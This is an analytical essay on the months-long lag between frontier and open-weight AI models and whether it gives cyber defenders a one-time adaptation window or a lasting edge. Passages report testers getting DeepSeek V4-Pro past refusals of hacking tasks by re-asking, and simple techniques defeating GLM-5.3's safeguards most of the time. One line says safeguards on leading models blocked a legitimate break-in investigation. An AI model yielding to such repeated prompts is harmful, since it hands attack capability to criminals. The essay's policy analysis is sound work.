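# The lag between frontier and widely available AI: a one-time window to adapt, or a standing advantage for defenders

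## The lag, and the two ways of reading it

A few companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models first. Some months later, other developers publish models of similar ability that anyone can download and run. The delay matters for security because a model that finds a flaw in, say, a hospital's software helps both the engineer who repairs the flaw and the criminal who uses it to break in. During the delay, a company can offer its model to the engineer and make it hard for the criminal to get.

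Some researchers and officials see the lag as a limited time in which society must prepare for a particular danger before the means to cause it become common. Others think defenders who always receive the newest model might stay ahead for good, because the leading companies have usually built something better by the time an older ability has spread.

### Closed and open-weight models

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model.

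A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, so a model can lose that status within months without changing.

A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private, and open-weight if the developer releases them. Every request to a closed model goes over the internet through an interface that the developer controls. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, run classifiers (programs that flag or block dangerous requests), ban a user, repair a safeguard after someone finds a way round it, or withdraw the model altogether.

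An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, change and run outside the developer's control. Once the model is released, the developer can't monitor how copies are used on private computers, and nobody can recall them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible.

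Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one safeguard that remains when someone downloads the weights, but that person can often undo it with little effort. AISI's testers did not need to undo it when DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused some of their hacking tasks. They asked again a few times until it complied. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which sells a competing product, so their remark that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own models deserves some caution, but their finding about GLM-5.3 fits what AISI saw.

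Open weights also benefit defenders, among others. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to anyone, and no supplier can alter or switch off the version it relies on. But an open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

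*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that the distinction between open and closed models oversimplifies how they are released in practice. For example, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

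### Lag, lead and parity

The lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a frontier model and when it appears in models that anyone can use without safeguards. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put it at about three months for general ability as of 3 December 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put it at six to seven months for cyber abilities as of October.

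Both ends of that interval are uncertain. Raschka measures from the public release of a closed model, but notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true lag longer. At the other end, some attackers don't need to wait for a model they can download. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out in *Beyond Glasswing* that a hostile state could build its own frontier model, or copy one by training on its answers. The lag is most informative about attackers who lack those resources and must use what is freely available.

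A lead is the difference in capability between defenders' and attackers' models at one moment, whereas the lag is a length of time. On the index that Raschka used, the best publicly available closed model scored 368 on 3 December and the best open-weight model scored 337. If defenders were using the closed model and attackers the open-weight one, the lead was 31 points and the lag was 93 days.

The distinction between lag and lead matters because they can change separately. If frontier models start to improve twice as fast while open-weight developers still need 93 days to match each advance, the lead roughly doubles but the lag stays the same. If frontier progress stalls instead, open-weight models catch up and the lead shrinks to nothing. Attackers and defenders then have parity, meaning they use equally capable models.

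How dangerous parity is depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with preventing or limiting the harm, given what each side invests. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the term to military and strategic studies. Defenders can cope with parity when the balance favours defence, but when it favours attack they need either a lead large enough to make up the difference or protection that does not depend on having the better model.

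### Attackers and defenders

In this debate, attackers are people who would use an AI capability to do serious harm, such as criminal gangs, terrorist groups and hackers working for a state. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses by AI companies indicating that malicious actors and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. Defenders are everyone who works to prevent or limit such harm, including software companies, the security staff of banks and power stations, and public health agencies.

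Attacker and defender are roles, and one organisation can play both. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises hospitals and companies on protecting themselves, but it is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that also breaks into foreign computers. An AI developer that gives "defenders" its newest model may therefore be giving it to a government that also carries out attacks. Security testers, too, often write working attacks to prove that a flaw needs repair, so a developer that looks only at the request may be unable to tell a tester from a criminal.

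Defenders also differ greatly in what they can do with a model. Ee and Kraprayoon contrast the large technology firms at the leading edge with "trailing-edge organizations" such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which often run critical systems and chronically underspend on security. The large firms may therefore have a lead over attackers that these organizations lack.

### The same six months, read in two ways

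One way to read the lag is as an adaptation window, a limited time to prepare for one particular capability before attackers have it. The policy researcher Helen Toner named this the "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. After that, attackers have the capability permanently, and whatever protection society has built must hold against it.

Defenders have a standing advantage if each new frontier model renews their lead over attackers in usable capability. Older capabilities still spread, but by then defenders have stronger ones that they can use to block or repair the harm older models make possible. On this view, there is no deadline as long as defenders keep renewing their lead.

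To see how much the two readings differ, suppose a developer completes a model in April that finds software flaws better than any before it, and gives it only to defenders. In October someone publishes an equally good open-weight model, and attackers start to use it. Events in 2026 followed a similar timetable. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected defenders in April, and by late September Fasano and colleagues judged that similarly capable models had reached malicious actors.

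In an invented example, the April model finds 1,000 serious flaws in a widely used operating system. By October the system's makers have written repairs for 900 of them, and users have installed 700 of those repairs. On the adaptation-window reading, the result is 700 flaws closed and 300 open. Of the open flaws, 100 have no repair and 200 are in the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on users' machines. The model defenders have in October hardly affects this result. The 700 installed repairs are hardening, meaning changes to a system that remove or block a class of attack and keep working when attackers improve.

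Someone who believes in a standing advantage would instead look at the model that defenders received in, say, September. Defenders can use it to find flaws that the attackers' model misses, write the 100 missing repairs faster, and spot an intruder who comes in through one of the 200 gaps. This last task, detection, means telling attacks or fakes from normal activity, and defenders must update their methods for it as attackers change. So 300 open flaws in October might be tolerable if the better model lets defenders close or guard each one before an attacker uses it.

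The difference is clearest if defenders stop getting new models in October. The 700 repairs stay in place, but the standing advantage starts to shrink immediately and is gone when the attackers' models catch up.

### What each reading asks of policy

Toner draws a related distinction between two kinds of policy target. A fixed-capability target means controlling access to a set level of capability, such as enough skill to guide a beginner through attacking the electricity grid or making smallpox at home. A frontier target means tracking whatever is most advanced at the time. A fixed level of capability becomes cheaper to reproduce after someone first achieves it, so a government would have to watch more and more people. The frontier stays expensive, and few organisations can reach it.

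Keeping the April model's abilities away from attackers for ever would be a fixed-capability target, while ensuring that defenders always have the best model available is a frontier target. People who argue for a standing advantage are therefore claiming that society can meet a fixed-capability danger by pursuing a frontier target. Toner has heard people argue, for example, for using GPT-6-level defence against GPT-5-level hacks, and grants that this approach can work to some extent in some cases.

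The choice between these readings affects what governments build and how long they fund it. If the lag is a window, governments face a deadline, and the natural response is a set of public projects, such as replacing old software, training water company staff and stockpiling protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, use the term adaptation for the general aim of reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. Several official bodies have adopted this stance towards cyberattacks. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told organisations in June 2026 to prepare. According to Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the agencies no longer believe that anyone can restrict AI's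 cyber capabilities to benign users.

A standing advantage instead calls for a permanent institution to decide, for each new model, who counts as a defender, how long everyone else must wait, and what happens to those who pass the model on. Such arrangements are generally called differential access, which means shaping who can use advanced AI capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes three levels, Promote Access, Manage Access and Deny by Default, under which the most capable models generally go only to the most mature defenders.

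Companies already differ over whether such restrictions should end. Z.ai limited GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners for two weeks, then let anyone download it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, and the requirement has no end date.

Permanent priority access also makes defenders dependent on a closed model, which they can lose through a price rise or another country's export decision. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats this danger as a matter of national cyber defence. Repairs that are already installed do not carry this risk. But a programme of public works assumes that the work can be finished. If each new model uncovers another thousand flaws, October's deadline is only the first of many, and a country that disbanded its effort after meeting it would soon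 be exposed again.

A government can act on both readings. Ee and Kraprayoon want defenders to use the head start to repair and distribute, and want policy to widen the gap between what defenders and attackers can do. Toner likewise counts defence with frontier models as part of using the window well. Under either reading, having a capable model does not guarantee protection. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes a sensible test for any claim that restriction gains time. Whoever makes the claim should name the people restriction affects, list the substitutes they could turn to, and state what protection can be in place and by when.

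The answers will probably differ by domain. An installed software patch can last for years, whereas a filter that catches cloned voices may fail against the next generation of cloning tools and need constant updates. In biology, a better model might design a vaccine quickly, but factories would still have to make it and clinics would have to administer it. The length of the lag may also vary by domain. AISI cautions that its measurements cover cyber abilities and can't be used to draw conclusions about others.

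## Why the best models can stay ahead while older capabilities spread

Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, so abilities that only the richest companies could once afford reach smaller companies and eventually individuals. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the richest companies can keep their lead even as these abilities spread.

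### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues relate a model's performance, p, to i, the money its developer invests in computing power to train it. At time t, p = fₜ(i), and a larger investment gives higher performance. Performance here means a direct measurement, such as how accurately the model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do as a result, such as write working code, and it may appear quite suddenly as performance improves.

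The function f converts dollars into calculations and calculations into performance. Both conversions improve over time. According to estimates that Pilz and colleagues cite, the number of calculations AI chips perform per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Every nine months between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computation needed to train an image classifier to a given accuracy. The cost of training a classifier to correctly label 93% of a standard set of pictures fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

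It follows that fₜ₊₁(i) > fₜ(i) for any budget i, so someone who spends the same sum next year gets a better model. This is the performance effect. The same improvement also makes a given level of performance cheaper, which is the access effect. If performance p* costs i* this year, i* will buy more than p* next year, and because f rises with spending, a smaller budget will be enough for p*.

Both effects show up in figures from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored 148. Kimi K2.5 used less than a tenth as much training computation as GPT-5, though Epoch AI marks its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative. By the time Kimi K2.5 came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, which scored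 154.

### Three developers and Capability X

Pilz and colleagues imagine three groups of developers whose spending stays constant. The groups are large compute investors, who spend heavily to advance the frontier; secondary actors, who build models on moderate budgets; and compute-limited actors, who are individuals, academics and small projects. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain threshold. At first, no group can reach that threshold. As efficiency improves, large compute investors reach it first, then secondary actors, and finally compute-limited actors.

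The numbers in the table are invented. Suppose that training a model with Capability X costs $1 billion at the starting prices, and that a dollar buys ten times as much effective computation with each step in the table. Each cell shows what the computation a budget buys at that step would have cost at the starting prices.

| | Large investor, spends $100 million | Secondary actor, spends $10 million | University group, spends $1 million |
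|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Step 1 | $1 billion (has X) | $100 million | $10 million |
| Step 2 | $10 billion (has X) | $1 billion (has X) | $100 million |
| Step 3 | $100 billion (has X) | $10 billion (has X) | $1 billion (has X) |

By step 3 everyone has Capability X, but the large investor still trains with ten times the effective computation of the secondary actor, as it did at the start. It has probably found capabilities that nobody else has. A particular capability can therefore spread to everyone while the large investor keeps the same lead.

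The lag in this example depends on the gap between the two budgets and on how quickly a dollar comes to buy more. The secondary actor has a tenth of the large investor's budget, so it must wait until a dollar buys ten times as much, and if that takes four years, the lag is four years.

Language models have broadly followed this pattern. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, found that open models closed the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek V3 then roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024. But OpenAI had released o1 earlier that month, and Epoch AI scores o1 at 143, compared with 133 for DeepSeek V3.

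### What can end the lead

If performance has a ceiling, the leader stops improving once it gets there, while everyone else keeps catching up. Classifiers passed 99% accuracy on handwritten digits in the early 2000s, so spending more now improves them very little. The ceiling can also be practical, since an app that only has to recognise a fixed set of spoken commands does not improve when its model learns rarer words.

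Diminishing returns are a milder version of the same problem. The large investor in the table keeps its tenfold advantage in computation, but if the curve flattens, that advantage makes less and less difference to performance. Pilz and colleagues note that a small difference can still be decisive in direct competition. In algorithmic trading, for example, being slightly faster can be enough to win.

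Whether AI has reached a ceiling depends on the task. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model Z.ai released in June 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. On a mock high-school mathematics competition, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. The mathematics result mostly shows that the test is now too easy to separate the two models. Still, the better model offers very little extra to anyone whose task is no harder than that test.

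Followers can also get a capability without paying to develop it. When Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, people could use a model they could never have afforded to train. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the same benefit. Either way, whoever obtains the weights no longer lags behind that model, but still can't necessarily build its successor.

A third route is distillation, training a model on a rival's outputs, which requires only access to the rival's product. American companies have long accused Chinese developers of it. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Chinese developers released no flagship model for about two months after Anthropic and others strengthened their defences, and that many observers concluded they had depended on distillation all along. In October Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked fourth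 in the world on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

佘 treats this as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models advance only by distillation, and adds that Moonshot AI attributes the gains of the earlier Kimi K3 to its own architecture. The argument is partly reasonable. Moonshot AI advanced despite tighter defences, but that doesn't show the defences blocked all copying. Distillation is also better suited to catching up than to overtaking, since a rival's model must exist before anyone can learn from it.

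### What can widen it

The constant budgets in the example are unrealistic. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computation to train GPT-3 in 2020, and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023. If the large investor in the table doubled its budget at each step while the secondary actor's budget stayed constant, the large investor's advantage would grow from tenfold to eightyfold by step 3.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the world's quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Since 2022, 72% of global capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where the developers of the strongest open-weight models are based. But spending can't grow exponentially forever, and Pilz and colleagues expect this advantage to widen only for a limited time.

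The example also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods, although developers can keep theirs secret. In 2019 OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2, but in 2023 it disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. When a method is secret, other developers must rediscover it, learn of it through a leak or hire someone who knows it. Some leading companies also design their own chips, which they get earlier and probably more cheaply than their customers do.

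*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may also gain an advantage by continually training their models on user feedback. Open-weight developers get less of this feedback because they can't see how people use their copies of the models.

### How long the lag is

Researchers generally measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's score and looking back for the closed model that first did as well.

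For its July 2026 estimate of cyber abilities, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst might manage to others that need ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. AISI also tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range imitates a company with about 20 computers, and a full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this range as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

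AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats results from its cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. When a model stalls on one, the testers also can't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. But CAISI, using different tests, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to Opus 4.6's.

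The newest result is consistent with this. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the models on three new ranges with stronger security. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI judges that the gap has broadly held since July, while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

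Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models in general ability by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, its researchers found the latest date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Their previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Barry's October 2026 figure of 6 to 7 months comes from a cyber version of the same index, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.

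The latest figure for general ability is Raschka's, which puts Kimi K3.1 Pro three months behind the frontier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. Among earlier releases, Raschka found that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95. There is no clear trend in these numbers.

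### Why the figures differ

Epoch AI's and CAISI's results differ on whether open-weight models are further behind on cyber than on other things. Epoch AI's two figures suggest that they are, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall, where its closest match was GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The measured lag probably depends at least as much on the choice of tests as on the subject.

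Open models trail the best models by more when developers can't see the tests in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a software test that CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

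The estimated lag also depends on the statistical rule for catching up. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of repeated simulations of the scores, which is a lenient standard. If the model must have the higher score outright, the estimated lag grows from four months to six.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot AI released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag is therefore shortest when measured at release.

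None of these figures includes the time a model spends in private before its release. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The measured lag is four months, but the capability existed for seven months before anyone could download it. Companies may also withhold their best models altogether, and Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results. AISI says that even Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model.

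Those extra months help defenders only if they have access to the private model. Selected defenders had early access to Mythos Preview, but others may get less from closed models than they would expect from the scores, because CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off that stay on in the public versions. Axios reported that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in because the safeguards on leading American models blocked the work.

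### Has an open-weight model matched Claude Mythos Preview?

An open-weight model probably matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview between late August and early November 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. GLM-5.2 was clearly weaker in June, judging by its ExploitBench score, but its successor GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in late August, is harder to judge. Axios reported that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at developing attacks from them.

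Fasano and colleagues write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks without human help. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that GLM-5.3 crosses the Mythos threshold "by all measures". Lambert thinks many people exaggerated the danger of an open-weight Mythos, while Anthropic has warned of that danger more than most, so their agreement about GLM-5.3 carries some weight.

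However, this doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 is equal to Mythos Preview. Barry estimates a lag of 6 to 7 months. If that is counted back from the release of the weights, GLM-5.3 would match the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. If it is counted back from the estimate's publication in mid-October, GLM-5.3 would match the closed models of March or April. GLM-5.3 may well do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but succeed less often.

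The evidence is firmer for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs comparably to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview, and AISI treats it as representing the frontier of closed models in June, so Kimi K3.1 Pro has very likely matched Mythos Preview as well. The lag for this capability was therefore a little under five months if GLM-5.3 also matched Mythos Preview, and about seven months if only Kimi K3.1 Pro did.

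Mythos Preview itself improved during this period. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a newer version that completed a cyber range no model had finished before. An open-weight model could match the April version and still fall short of the newer one.

### From lag to lead

The value of a six-month lag depends on how much frontier models improve in that time. AISI tracks this by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Results from the research organisation METR imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

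If the length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles every D months, and the attackers' model is L months behind the defenders', the defenders' model can complete tasks 2^(L/D) times as long. With a lag of 6 months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, that is 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4 times as long, so when attackers can automate a one-hour task, defenders can automate one of about 2 hours 25 minutes. If progress is slower and the doubling time is 12 months, the factor falls to about 1.4, and defenders can automate a task of only about 1 hour 25 minutes.

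| Lag | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.4 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 7 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

The lead therefore depends on the speed of progress as well as the length of the lag, so it can change even when the lag stays constant. A four-month lag during fast progress and a seven-month lag during slower progress both give a lead of about 1.8 times.

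The shorter lag in AISI's July estimate may help attackers less than it appears to. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months throughout, the fall in the lag from about 8 months to about 5.5 (the midpoints of AISI's ranges) cut frontier models' lead in task length from 3.3 times to 2.3 times. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than the trend predicted. If progress has sped up for good, the lead may have shrunk less or not at all.

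On indices of general ability, too, the lag in time and the lead in points are only loosely related. Epoch AI first reported an average lag of three months and a lead of about 7 points, and later four months and 8 points, so the lag grew by a third but the lead by only about a seventh. On Raschka's index, Amazon Ergo trailed by almost twice as many days as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but by only about one and a half times as many points.

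The lead can also change much faster than the lag. 佘 reports that in October Artificial Analysis calculated that releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would cut the closed models' lead on its Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. By early December the lead was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Some of that swing may come from changes to the index, whose tests differ between versions, but Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models in the meantime.

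The multiples in the table also deserve some caution. AISI's set contains only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so these tests can no longer show how far ahead the best models are. The tasks are also self-contained exercises, and a model that handles tasks 2.4 times as long does not make a defender 2.4 times as safe.

Attackers keep gaining capabilities even if defenders maintain a 2.4-times lead. When attackers' models can complete ten-hour tasks, defenders' models will manage 24-hour ones, but attackers will be able to automate every attack that would take an expert ten hours or less.

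## The argument for a one-time window

Toner begins her 2025 argument by accepting that AI could soon make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that one success could kill thousands or even millions. Others conclude from this that governments must keep such models out of general circulation indefinitely. She thinks such control would be invasive and ineffective, and would rather use the lag to make attacks harder and less damaging.

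Bernardi and colleagues made a similar case a year earlier, and divided adaptation into three kinds of measure. If criminals use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff, the company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can train staff to spot such emails and let fewer people open sensitive files (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a successful theft does less damage (remedy).

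None of these measures requires a better model than the criminals have. In a 2025 interview on the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast, Helen Toner made the same point about bioterrorism, where much depends on how well the FBI detects plots early.

Toner doesn't set her argument out as a list, but it needs four premises:

1. Frontier models give warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.
2. People know which changes would protect society, and can afford them.
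3. They can finish those changes before the capability spreads.
4. The changes keep working afterwards, without a better model.

### How much warning the frontier gives

Trends in test scores have given fairly good warning so far. According to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, security researchers predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models scored about 80% in early 2026, and Mythos Preview then scored 93%.

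But a dangerous skill can appear much more abruptly than a test score rises. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's models tried to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, without some of the browser's defences in place. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this, and only a month earlier the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

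Toner's argument can still hold after a surprise like this. Poor forecasting leaves defenders less time to prepare, but they still have the lag, because Anthropic found the skill in testing months before anyone could download a model that had it.

They have no such warning if the skill first appears in a model that people can already download. Toner worries that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes such models much better at hacking. Attackers can also get better results from an existing model by spending more on each attempt. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which measured the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete. For GPT-5.3 Codex, that length rose from 3.1 hours of expert work to 10.5 when the researchers let it process ten million tokens (fragments of text) instead of two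 million. Anyone who tests an open-weight model with too few tokens may therefore underestimate what attackers can do with it.

Defenders can also know what attackers will be able to do without knowing how much harm they will cause. Lambert argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws, followed a few weeks later. Lambert largely kept the original view, but was nervous about it and conceded that "fine" understates the disruption for anyone who wasn't expecting a turbulent period.

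### Whether people know what to do, and can pay for it

For cybersecurity, Toner suggests teaching infrastructure operators about the coming threats and helping them change their practices, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She then says these are not the right recommendations, because she isn't an expert in the field. Her argument for urgent preparation is weaker because she can't say exactly what to prepare.

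Many of the weaknesses to fix are familiar, at least in software. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August 2026, lists several, including unpatched software, weak authentication and excessive permissions. OpenAI sells AI for this work, but security engineers have given similar advice for years. Many organisations still haven't followed it, which suggests that they lack money and staff more than knowledge.

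Finding software flaws has become cheap. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems. Repairs cost more, and someone has to install them. One US government programme is spending over $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems alone.

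Ee and Kraprayoon reply that cybercrime already costs the world hundreds of billions of dollars, so even a modest increase would cost far more than a national defence programme. That is a good argument for public spending, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to pay for its own repairs. They also doubt that security companies will build products for such a small and fragmented group of customers without government help. So the second premise is plausible for society as a whole, provided governments pay for those who can't.

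### Finishing before the capability spreads

The third premise is the hardest to defend. In her Cognitive Revolution interview, Toner contrasted a disaffected teenager, who could use a new model almost at once, with thousands of American infrastructure operators who must work through very old code. The blogger jyn, writing about the shrinking window in September 2026, argues that installing repairs is harder than writing them. Repairs to critical systems often require an in-person visit, or a gradual rollout to avoid an outage. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that the new models have sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair.

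Repairs can even help attackers. Mozilla publishes the code of some Firefox fixes before users receive the update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. A defender who begins a repair may therefore have only days to finish it, however long the lag between models is.

Ee and Kraprayoon think extra time can also hide a problem. They compare it to China's zero-Covid policy, which kept infections very low for about two years. When the policy ended, many elderly people were still unvaccinated and China's vaccines were weaker than Western ones, so a wave of deaths followed.

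They still think the time is worth having, if defenders start with what matters most. Defenders could start where one improvement protects many others, as when a cloud company's better security protects all its customers. They could also start where an attack would do the most harm, putting power and water ahead of shopping malls. This makes the third premise more realistic, but also weaker. Defenders need to do only enough to prevent the worst attacks, and the organisations left until last may still be exposed when the window closes.

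### Whether the protection lasts

jyn warns that defences that work today may not work in a year, and therefore wants governments to require regular testing instead of particular techniques. If that is true of most defences, finishing in time achieves little.

However, some of jyn's own recommendations should remain useful for much longer than a year. These include disconnecting critical systems from the internet and no longer writing new software in C and C++, languages in which a small mistake can let an attacker corrupt a program's memory. These measures don't depend on knowing which flaw an attacker will find next. How long ordinary repairs help depends more on whether software has a finite number of flaws.

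Toner too relies only partly on lasting protection. She also wants defensive products designed to benefit from continuing advances in AI. Her window is a deadline for both building these products and making permanent repairs.

### The timing condition

The third premise can be written as an inequality. Let W be the date when defenders learn that a capability is coming, S the date when it spreads to attackers, and A the time that defenders need to adapt. They finish in time if

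A ≤ S − W.

The right-hand side is the length of the window. For Mythos Preview, W was 7 April 2026 at the latest and, if GLM-5.3 was its equal, S was late August. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw at most 135 days after reporting it to the software's makers. If Anthropic reported a flaw on 7 April and the makers used all of that time, the fix would have been ready on 20 August, leaving users only days to install it before the weights came out.

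The answer depends on the defender, as an invented example shows. In January, a developer reveals that its model has a new hacking skill, and an open-weight model has the same skill six months later. A browser maker needs two months to write fixes and one month to deliver them through automatic updates, so its A is 3 and it finishes three months before the open-weight model has the skill. A water company needs four months to find the money, eight to replace its outdated control computers during planned shutdowns, and six to train staff and test the new system. Its A is 18, so it finishes a year too late.

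S also depends on the attacker. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China either already has models like Mythos Preview or will have them in slightly less than a year. Defenders who worry about Chinese state hackers may therefore never have had a window. Criminals, however, may be slow to use the models they can download. Saxe's *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) points out that AI capable of deceiving people has been widely available for a few years without transforming how attackers work. If criminals also need time to adapt, defenders have longer than S − W.

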